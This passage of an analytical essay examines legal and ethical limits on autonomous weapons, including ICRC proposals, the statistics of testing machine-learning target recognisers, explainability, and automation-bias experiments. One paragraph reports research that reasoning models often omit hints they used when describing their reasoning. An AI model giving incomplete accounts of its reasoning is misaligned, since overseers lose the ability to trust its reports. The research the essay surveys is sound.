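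The method also depends on knowing *p*, *D* and *R*. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* identified two main omissions in the draft, one of which was a clear duty on users to understand the weapon and its likely effects in context. A later draft dropped the requirement that effects be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch considered the later draft's limits important but urged states to restore the requirement. The limits depend on both the duty and the requirement, because a commander who doesn't know how often the weapon makes mistakes in a given kind of place can only guess at a safe area, and may set a limit that is far too wide.

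### The military cost

Long endurance and wide coverage are among the main reasons to buy these weapons, which are most useful where jamming prevents remote control. Limits reduce their usefulness most there, because the limits have to be tighter when no one can supervise the weapons. An enemy that learns the munitions loiter for an hour can keep its tanks under cover for that long. If the munitions destroy themselves whenever they lose their link, the enemy can also defeat them with a jammer.

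Shorter searches seem to have a real drawback, but they are probably worthwhile if the commander checks the area again before each launch. Suppose an army replaces one 10-hour search of the 4 square kilometres with 40 searches of 15 minutes. The single search produces 0.25 expected errors. The 40 short ones produce between 0.25 and 0.56, depending on whether the next munition might misclassify a vehicle that an earlier one classified correctly. So dividing up a search doesn't reduce mistakes by itself, but it lets the commander cancel a launch if a column of refugees has arrived. If the commander authorises all 40 launches in the morning, the army gains nothing from dividing up the search.

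Armies also have military reasons to want limits. Boulanin and colleagues found that all the autonomous weapons in use at the time had strictly defined parameters, because a weapon that behaves unexpectedly endangers its own side and can disrupt the wider operation. A commander with troops advancing towards the search area, for example, wants the munition to stop on time. That interest is weaker when the only people in the area are enemy soldiers and civilians, so limits that protect civilians can't depend on military prudence alone.

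## Whether autonomous weapons may be aimed at people

Limiting the types of target raises the question of whether a target profile may describe a human being at all. The ICRC thinks it may not. In its August 2026 working paper, it asked the Group to add two rules:

- States may not develop or use autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The December 2025 draft had contained no such ban.
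- States may use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature". This would restore, in more precise words, the restriction to military objects that the July draft had dropped.

When the Chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, the changes he listed included neither rule, according to the United Nations transcript.

The first rule distinguishes anti-personnel weapons, aimed at people, from anti-materiel weapons, aimed at objects. The distinction depends on what triggers the weapon, not on who dies, so a munition that dives on a tank and kills its crew is anti-materiel. The rule also doesn't cover a drone that steers itself into a soldier its operator has chosen, because the ICRC doesn't count locking on to a chosen target as autonomy in the relevant sense.

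The second rule relies on the legal definition of a military objective. An attacker may destroy an object if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A hill can qualify by location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by purpose, and a hotel that houses soldiers by use. Tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships and military radars qualify by nature. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a fuller statement of its legal position, would confine autonomous weapons to objects that qualify by nature. Even these objects can lose their status as targets. For example, destroying a tank on its way to the scrapyard might offer no military advantage.

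### Surrender, wounds and civilians

A soldier who has surrendered, or is too badly hurt to fight, is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and IHL forbids attacking them. Sensors register shapes, heat and movement, which are poor evidence of surrender or injury. States have never agreed on a single sign of surrender. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may move much like one who is about to aim. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines for treatment. The ICRC adds that using autonomous weapons in swarms could amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

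This argument doesn't apply equally to every weapon. Nobody expects an artillery shell to detect a white flag, because its flight leaves hardly any time to surrender, but a munition that searches for an hour leaves plenty. A short limit on search time would therefore answer part of the objection, but it wouldn't protect soldiers who were already lying wounded when the weapon arrived.

Civilians raise a different difficulty because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may shoot the thief if the theft is meant to help the enemy, which counts as taking part, but not if the thief wants to sell the weapons. The two thefts look the same, so a better camera wouldn't help an autonomous weapon tell them apart.

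Autonomous weapons aimed at people are also hard to test. Testers can measure how often a munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, because everyone agrees on which vehicles are tanks. But two lawyers who have seen the same footage may disagree about whether a person was a lawful target, so testers have no agreed answers to score the weapon against.

Human soldiers also get this wrong. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, argues that the fair test is how well soldiers comply with the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article in a national security journal, regards today's autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal war. An advocacy paper from the ICRC (2026) answers that the most technologically sophisticated wars of the present have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That is weak evidence about autonomous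 weapons, because much of the devastation comes from weapons that people aim. Comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers is reasonable in principle, but it requires error rates for both, and there is no agreed way to measure those rates when the targets are people.

### Dignity

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Maya Brehm, distinguishes "targeting the wrong people" from "targeting people wrongly". A perfect sensor would solve only the first problem.

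UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that Heyns raised the second problem with the Human Rights Council in 2013. He said that taking any human life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation" and that war without reflection is "mechanical slaughter". The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that whoever decides to kill must recognise the target as a human being and understand what the death means. On this view, a weapon that kills a soldier because a shape matched a profile wrongs that soldier, even if the target was lawful and the weapon made no mistake.

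The dignity view faces the same objection as the argument about killing for the right reasons, since artillery officers also shell people they have never seen. Its defenders can answer that the officer at least considered a particular place and time and judged that killing whoever was there was justified, whereas someone who launches a searching munition hasn't considered where or when the person will die.

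When an autonomous weapon briefly searches a single wood that soldiers might otherwise have shelled, the two attacks differ little in how they treat the dignity of the people there. The dignity argument therefore seems to establish only a difference of degree, whereas a ban needs a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons.

Article 36 also makes an argument that doesn't depend on deliberation. A profile of a person has to be made of features such as clothing, gestures, height or apparent sex, and people can't easily change some of them. Critics made this complaint about American "signature strikes", drone attacks on unidentified men whose characteristics fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. They said the categories left civilian men of military age with less protection than other civilians. A shell doesn't select people by their features. But people took part in every signature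 strike, so this is an argument against a kind of profile, whether a person or a machine applies it.

### Police use

Human rights law allows police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort, whereas a soldier in wartime may attack an enemy soldier who poses no immediate threat. Although a target profile might show who someone is, it can't show that every alternative has failed. Heyns warned in 2013 that governments could turn autonomous weapons on domestic enemies, demonstrators and drug suspects. A year later he doubted that police could use even a remotely piloted armed drone with the minimum force required, according to Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014). The ICRC also expects armed groups, criminals and terrorists to acquire anti-personnel systems once armies have them.

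A CCW rule would have little direct effect on police. It would affect them mainly through its ban on development, because companies would have no armies to sell to. Even that ban might not cover a weapon designed only to injure, since the Group's 2026 characterisation covers systems that can cause loss of life.

### The people inside the tank

A tank has a crew of three or four, and a warship may carry hundreds of people. If being killed by a sensor match offends a soldier's dignity, it presumably offends a sailor's too. Article 36 accepts that many of its objections extend to anti-materiel weapons, which it thinks may be justifiable in limited circumstances that nobody has yet defined. The dignity argument therefore can't explain why autonomous weapons should be allowed to target tanks but not soldiers.

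The difficulty of recognition better explains why weapons aimed at people are treated differently from those aimed at tanks. Tanks have distinctive shapes, and civilians hardly ever travel in them. Even so, a munition designed to detect only tanks would miss a crew opening the hatch to surrender. Some armies also build ambulances on the hulls of armoured personnel carriers, and international humanitarian law protects these ambulances despite the shared hull.

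The line is a compromise that gives up the uses with the highest risk of error and keeps most of those that armies already rely on. Weapons law has long distinguished between people and equipment. States banned exploding bullets for use against people in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995, but armies kept explosive ammunition and lasers for use against equipment. The German army took a similar position in a 2019 paper, which raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against people. Others treat the ban as a minimum. *Working Paper #2* (2018), from Sharkey's committee, ICRAC, proposed a general ban on autonomous weapons, with narrow exceptions for automatic defence and none for human targets. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) insisted on a ban on anti-personnel systems but still backed the Group's text, which lacked one,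 as a basis for negotiation.

### A defender short of soldiers

The best military argument against the ban concerns a small army that has to hold a long front against infantry. It has too few soldiers to watch every field, and the enemy jams its radios, so it needs a weapon that can stop people on its own. *Out of the loop*, by the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, observes that the law of war was never meant to ensure a "fair fight". It balances military necessity against humanity, and a state may legitimately want to spare its own troops.

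Supporters of the ban can reply that the defender would keep every gun that a person fires, mines that a soldier detonates by command, and autonomous weapons against the armoured vehicles that bring infantry forward. But the guns and mines need either people at the front or a working link to the weapons, and the defender is short of people. The ban would therefore still weaken the defence, and the history of the mine ban gives some idea of how governments weigh such a loss.

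The ICRC's proposal takes its test, whether a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers the weapon, from the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. Delval and Rogers (2026) point out in *Legality and Reality* that the treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines and that Russia, China and the United States never joined it. The treaty nevertheless had 166 members at its height, and the ICRC credits it with greatly reducing the number of mine victims.

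Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland were to follow early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of withdrawals from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said that leaving would let it start planning to reintroduce the mines to supplement its defences, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland intend to produce new ones. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't allow a country to withdraw while it is at war. In December 2025 the US defence secretary lifted the geographic limits on American use of mines.

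The ICRC argues that the most successful weapons bans, on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, came before armies had fielded the weapons, so nobody had to give them up. This supports acting quickly, since the ICRC says armies still use autonomous weapons mostly against objects. But I doubt that timing fully explains why those bans succeeded.

Blinding lasers offered armies little that they couldn't get in other ways, but a weapon that holds ground against infantry is valuable to the states that feel most exposed. Those are the states that left the mine treaty, though more than 150 members stayed.

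A country that leaves the Ottawa Treaty may bury mines that nobody can switch off, yet the ICRC's first rule would bar it from using a sentry gun that fires at people by itself, even if a soldier could turn the gun off.

### Hard cases

The table applies each of the two rules on its own. The verdicts are inferences from the wording.

| What triggers the weapon | Ban on weapons triggered by people | Restriction to military objectives by nature |
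|---|---|---|
| A tank with its crew | Allowed | Allowed |
| A soldier on a motorcycle | Unclear | Forbidden |
| An army cargo truck with a driver | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| A civilian pickup carrying fighters | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Anyone who enters a closed border strip | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The motorcycle shows why the ICRC wants both rules. A moving motorcycle always has a rider, so a motorcycle profile arguably represents a person, though an army could say that its munition targets motorcycles, which are objects. The second rule avoids this argument, because a motorcycle is a civilian object until a soldier uses it for fighting.

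The crewed truck is a harder case. A truck built for an army is plausibly military by nature, and its driver's presence makes no difference under either rule. But its outline may resemble a civilian lorry's. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, which existing law forbids. So a commander can't tell from the category alone whether the truck is a lawful target, because it may be one on an empty military road but not on a motorway.

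The rule would create a perverse incentive to use pickups, because fighters in civilian vehicles would be safe from autonomous attack while an army in marked armour would not. Supporters can reply that the fighters would be safe only from weapons that choose their own targets. A drone operator who sees them loading a mortar into a pickup may still attack it, and a person would look before deciding whether to attack a family fleeing in the same model.

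A closed border is the most favourable case for an anti-personnel weapon. The army fences a strip, puts up signs, broadcasts warnings and sets a gun to fire at anyone inside. It can argue that no civilian has any reason to be there, but refugees, smugglers, lost children and enemy deserters trying to surrender also cross closed borders. Article 36 objects that such zones reverse the burden of proof, because anyone who enters has to show that they aren't a target, whereas the law requires the attacker to establish that they are. In peacetime, the gun would also have to meet the human rights standard that lethal force be a last resort, which it can't do if it fires at everyone. The army could keep the same sensors and have a soldier decide whether to fire, but a soldier would then have to stay awake at the screen all night.

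## Understanding and predicting a machine-learning weapon

The search calculation in the discussion of limits assumed that the munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. Someone has to measure that error rate, and the commander has to know whether it holds in the town where the crew is about to launch. Both tasks are harder if engineers trained the munition to recognize targets from examples instead of writing rules for it to follow.

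An operator can understand how a weapon works without being able to predict what it will do in a particular place, and the reverse is also possible. For example, the Harpy's trigger is easy to understand because it reacts to radar signals, but its crew can't predict which radar it will hit. A navy might know from thousands of trials that a munition attacks warships and ignores ferries, even though no engineer can explain how its software tells them apart.

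Diplomats tend to ask that these weapons be both predictable and understandable. In a description of *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 study by its researcher Arthur Holland Michel, UNIDIR (2021) summed up the demand as AI that does what people expect, for intelligible reasons. When UNIDIR announced the study in *Mystery Machines* (2020), it complained that it was still unclear what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for such a system, and how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold.

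"Predictable" has two meanings. *Technical predictability* is the degree to which a weapon performs in use as it did in tests. *Operational predictability* is the degree to which its user can foresee what it will do on a given mission, which also depends on what the weapon encounters there. For example, a munition that never misidentifies a tank could still surprise its commander by finding one beside a school. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) frames predictability as the question "what will an AI system do?" and applies it to correct outcomes as well as mistakes.

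Operational predictability can come from the situation as much as from the machine. *Increasing complexity* (2023), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes this point about older weapons that, like the ship's gun discussed earlier, fire at incoming projectiles close to their users.

### Rules and trained recognisers

An engineer who writes a rule for an anti-radar munition might specify a band of frequencies and a pattern of pulses. Anyone who reads the rule can work out whether a given signal will set off the weapon, even if nobody has tested that signal.

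To train a recogniser, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, lorries and tractors, and a program adjusts millions of the recogniser's internal numbers until its output mostly agrees with the labels. Given a new picture, the recogniser produces a score, say 0.93 for "tank", and the munition attacks if the score passes a threshold.

None of those numbers defines a tank. The training preserves whatever separates the pictures, which may be the gun and the tracks or the mud around the tanks, like the snow behind the wolves in the classifier described earlier. A higher threshold means fewer attacks on tractors and more missed tanks, but it doesn't stop the classifier from relying on a false clue. The score isn't a reliable warning either, because AI can behave confidently even when it is wrong, as Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) point out in guidance written partly for military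 readers.

Weapons that follow written rules also make mistakes. An anti-radar munition, for example, may well home in on a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. But engineers can foresee that mistake by reading the rule, whereas they usually have to test a machine-learning recogniser to discover its mistakes.

### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose testers show the munition one civilian vehicle after another and count a failure whenever it would have attacked. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, to a close approximation:

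highest rate not ruled out = 3 ÷ *n*

A thousand trials without a failure don't establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because a munition that fails at exactly that rate would pass them all 37 percent of the time. Testers need about 3,000 trials, and more if the munition fails in any of them.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
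| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames of the same 30 tractors are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and 30 trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 10 percent.

Testing under varied conditions takes many more trials. Four kinds of weather and light in four kinds of terrain give 16 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each takes 48,000 trials without a failure. If the testers spread 3,000 trials evenly instead, each combination gets about 188, enough to show only a rate below 1.6 percent. The overall figure of 1 in 1,000 then holds only for a war with the same mixture of conditions as the tests.

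Suppose 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, and that the munition wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 50 when there is snow and none otherwise. It would still have a 30 percent chance of completing the trials without a wrong attack. If a crew then launches it over a snowy district, on the 15-minute search that encounters 14 civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.28, compared with 0.014 on the army's figures. The munition would wrongly attack at least one civilian vehicle in about one search in four, rather than one in 70.

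### Outside the tested conditions

Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data used to train and test it. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a case in December 2021. The Air Force had fed experimental targeting software with images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. It then tried data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. On the second sensor's data, the software was right about 25 percent of the time, though its confidence was about 90 percent.

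People can also cause the shift deliberately. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how American engineers spent days training a detector on marines walking around in front of it, then challenged eight marines to approach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

In a war, an enemy could use similar tricks to make tanks look like lorries. If the army retrained its munition to attack disguised tanks, the munition would probably hit more real lorries. The ICRC mentions deception, hacking, spoofing and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. The testing arithmetic is valid only if the cases in use resemble a random draw from the cases in the tests, and an enemy has good reason to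 look for cases that testers missed.

*Known Unknowns*, a later UNIDIR report (Holland Michel, 2021), described such failures as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This is true of individual failures, but testers can often foresee the kinds of conditions that will cause them, so it matters which conditions they are required to test. The Group of Governmental Experts debated this on 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia and Mexico wanted a reference to "realistic" simulations, while Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary". A delegation from Utrecht University objected to deleting "variable" before "environments", because states could then test in a narrow range of settings that didn't reflect actual use.

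Kuntz (2025) warned that the US Department of Defense did not appear to be developing the tools it needs to predict the accuracy of its AI systems. *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (Davidovic and Regan, 2023) recommends testing a weapon throughout its life and fielding it gradually within clearly defined limits. An army following this advice might first use a munition only in empty desert, and use it over farmland only after trials there. Combat adds evidence slowly, however, because it may be impossible to check what a munition hit.

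Testers have even less chance of covering the possible conditions if the weapon relies on a language model, which can take in almost any report, message or image. The ICRC (2026) emphasises that "non-deterministic" AI, which may respond differently to the same input, makes weapons far less predictable. This randomness seems a smaller problem than the range of inputs, since random outcomes can be predictable on average, as a casino's takings are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said during the company's dispute with the Pentagon that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Varella reported. He was speaking of the models of early 2026, but a stronger model would also need trials in the conditions where an army intends to use it.

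### Learning in use and updates after approval

If a munition's software keeps learning after launch, the software that controls the strike differs from the version that passed the tests. The ICRC considers a weapon probably indiscriminate by nature if its functioning changes during an attack in ways its user can't foresee, and would ban such weapons outright.

The December 2025 draft's measure against weapons that change their own mission parameters applies only to significant changes. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reported that this limitation worried some observers. The words "mission parameters" may leave a larger gap. A munition ordered to attack tanks in six streets for one hour could learn in flight to classify a new kind of vehicle as a tank. On a narrow reading, none of its mission parameters would have changed, but the commander's assessment would be out of date.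 Human Rights Watch described the July 2026 draft as covering "target and mission parameters", which would close the gap if "target" includes what the recogniser classifies as a target.

Armies will probably change the software more often between missions. Engineers might add pictures of a new vehicle, retrain the recogniser and release a new version. The earlier 3,000 trials are weak evidence of how this version will perform, because retraining can improve recognition of one vehicle and worsen it for another. The engineers can rerun recorded trials with little effort, but if they used the earlier failures as training material, the results may overstate performance because the recogniser has already seen some of the test cases.

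The December draft called for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects and engages targets. Britain preferred "material", a more familiar standard in legal reviews, and the Chair used that word throughout his next draft. Under either wording, judging how much an update matters takes testing, so a workable rule would require at least some testing of every update. Observers at Acheson's meeting also wanted operators to receive new training after updates.

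*Who's to Blame (Part 5)* (Scherer, 2016) describes a hypothetical weapon model that fights lawfully in Latin America, the Caucasus and Polynesia. An American general then sends 50 units to cities in the Persian Gulf, one of which has already been in urban combat in the Caucasus. If the units learn from experience, that unit now differs from the other 49, and the army has no test record for it. If they don't learn, all 50 will be fighting in unfamiliar cities, and their record comes from other places.

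### What explanations add

Explanations could help engineers predict how a weapon will behave in untested conditions. If they know that a recogniser relies on the gun and tracks, they have some reason to expect it to work in snow, but if it relies on mud, they have reason to doubt that it will. A post in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. It arguably can in conditions where testers have watched it discriminate, but expecting it to do so elsewhere requires further evidence, which a good explanation might supply.

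Experiments cast doubt on many of the available explanations of a model's output. One common type of method is meant to colour the parts of a picture that influenced the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues scrambled the internal numbers of image recognisers, which destroys what they have learned. Some of the methods still produced much the same colouring, so the colours could hardly have shown what the recogniser had learned.

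Language models can describe their reasoning in words, but Chen, Benton and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that these descriptions leave things out. They put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

Explanations may also fail to help the people who read them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI adviser for judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the combined accuracy of person and machine.

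With an autonomous weapon, nobody reads the explanation before the strike. The munition could record which part of an image triggered it, but the crew would learn this only after it had hit the vehicle. Explanations are therefore most useful to engineers before use and to investigators afterwards. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues for a legal requirement of explicability, partly because it would help the lawyers who review new weapons and the courts that judge their use. The requirement would also prohibit some kinds of software altogether.

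### Do operators need to understand a missile?

Operators of a machine-learning weapon don't need to know its inner workings, just as soldiers fire missiles without knowing the physics of guidance. Even Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) refers to users' "functional understanding" as a key component of meaningful human control, which does not require a degree in computer science.

But soldiers can ignore the physics only because engineers have turned it into tables of range and accuracy. The laws of motion hold even where nobody has test-fired the missile, so engineers can calculate how cold air will affect it. They have no comparable law for predicting how a recogniser will classify a snow-covered tractor. The errors also differ, since an inaccurate missile usually lands near a point that a person chose, whereas a recognition error sends the munition accurately to the wrong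 vehicle.

Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown what they do. But a careful doctor asks whether the trials included children before giving the drug to a child. A commander using a machine-learning munition similarly needs to know the conditions testers used, which civilian vehicles the munition most often misidentified as tanks, and whether the unit has the version they tested. The commander can then decide whether the town and the day's weather are similar enough to the test conditions.

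### Four disputed words

An early version of the Group's rolling text called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. The December 2025 draft omitted these words. Human Rights Watch wanted them restored, arguing that control would not be meaningful without those characteristics. The four words returned in July 2026, in paragraph 39(c).

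On 2 September several delegations were willing to keep the clause on predictability, reliability and traceability but disagreed about the standard. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking how predictable and reliable a weapon had to be. Australia, France, Japan and Singapore wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would avoid demanding perfection but set no numerical threshold. Britain thought "traceable" misleading because, in technical use, it means that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an output, not that they can trace a weapon to an accountable person. Ukraine thought the clause reflected "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user wants a reliable weapon.

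The delegation from Utrecht University proposed a fallback that would address predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability in other paragraphs. A ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate already covered predictability, the provisions on testing and biased data covered much of reliability, and the requirement that people understand the weapon covered explainability. The rest of the text covered traceability least, so the delegation suggested adding a request that states keep operational logs.

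The adopted text is close to this fallback on explainability. It dropped the four words but kept "can be understood". The December draft had asked states to ensure that people actually understood the weapons, and the Chair weakened the verb because understanding is difficult to ensure. Under the new wording, as under the tracing condition, it might be enough for one engineer to understand the munition's limits, even if the crew has never heard of them.

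A commander may be able to anticipate the effects of an unreliable weapon, for example by knowing that a munition mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank. Without a standard of reliability, the decision to launch it depends on how the commander applies the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

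## Automation bias and rubber-stamping

An army that doubts its munition's reliability can have a person approve each strike. The software marks a vehicle as a tank, and the munition attacks only if an operator agrees. If the vehicle is really a farmer's tractor, this step protects the farmer only if the operator notices the mistake and refuses.

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks a school bus beside a real tank because the software didn't flag it. In a *commission error*, they act on the machine's wrong advice, as when an operator approves a strike on a tractor that the software misidentified as a target.

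The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people don't consult easily available contrary evidence, which is plausibly negligence. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

*Rubber-stamping* is formal approval by someone who hasn't examined what they are approving. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a quota of approvals or an order to accept whatever the software proposes. An operator under such an order might distrust the software and still approve every target, in which case the fault lies with the people who wrote the order.

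### Students and pilots

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier tested both errors for NASA in the 1990s. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew a simplified aircraft simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent for six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

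| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Followed, of the 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students followed about two thirds of the wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have revealed the mistakes. Yet they underestimated the aid's accuracy, thinking on average that it gave the right instruction 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors themselves.

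But the students with the aid also did better overall, because it helped them with the other 88 events. So an aid can cause new errors and still reduce the total. Whether that makes it worth using depends on how serious each error is, and firing at a tractor is far worse than missing a gauge.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference. Neither did telling students they must verify every instruction, or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Only teaching students about the two errors and how to avoid them helped. Students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training, but they made just as many omission errors.

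Professional pilots made automation bias errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them in simulated flights. Making pilots answerable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Naming a responsible person may therefore not secure control, because the assignment itself may not change what that person does. Pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared, so an operator who sincerely says afterwards that the screen confirmed the target may be wrong.

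### Choosing targets with an adviser

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied software that helps controllers redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Tests of a simple prototype showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. Designers therefore also had to identify which decisions not to automate. She warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that designers of such software don't always recognise the ethical problems it raises.

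Later experiments tested whether a robot could change people's minds about a target. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

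When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 percent in the second (423 people). Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot had told them it was fallible, but they had no way to find out that its advice was worthless.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task resembles a memory test more than real targeting. Participants were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and deferring to a second opinion is reasonable when you are close to guessing. The experiments show how badly deference can turn out when nobody has checked the adviser's accuracy, but not how often a trained analyst with time to study the images would defer.

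*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a larger survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had either seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

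Participants with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answers after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching can also mean correcting a wrong answer, so it isn't necessarily a sign of bias. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to welcome help.

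### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they measured how often people switched to wrong AI advice, using only rounds where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds, they estimated that cadets switched 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

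This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became commonplace in that time.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), whether the adviser was a machine or a person. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as good calibration, and preferring a tested adviser is sensible. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A cadet who relies on such assurances is protected only to the extent that they are accurate, and the same is true of a commander who relies on a munition's test record.

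### Advice from language models

Unlike a gauge or an alarm, a language model can argue for its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others.

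When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, participants could not tell the assistants apart, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the one that was always right.

These questions were about physics, probability and logic, not targets. But feedback is scarce in war. An operator who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside, and the people who assess the damage may work in another unit. The operator could therefore approve hundreds of recommendations without learning how reliable the software is.

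### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators can identify what the radar detects themselves, have the system identify threats and wait for a person to fire, or have it fire automatically unless a person stops it. The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, has comparable modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared how the two services use these systems.

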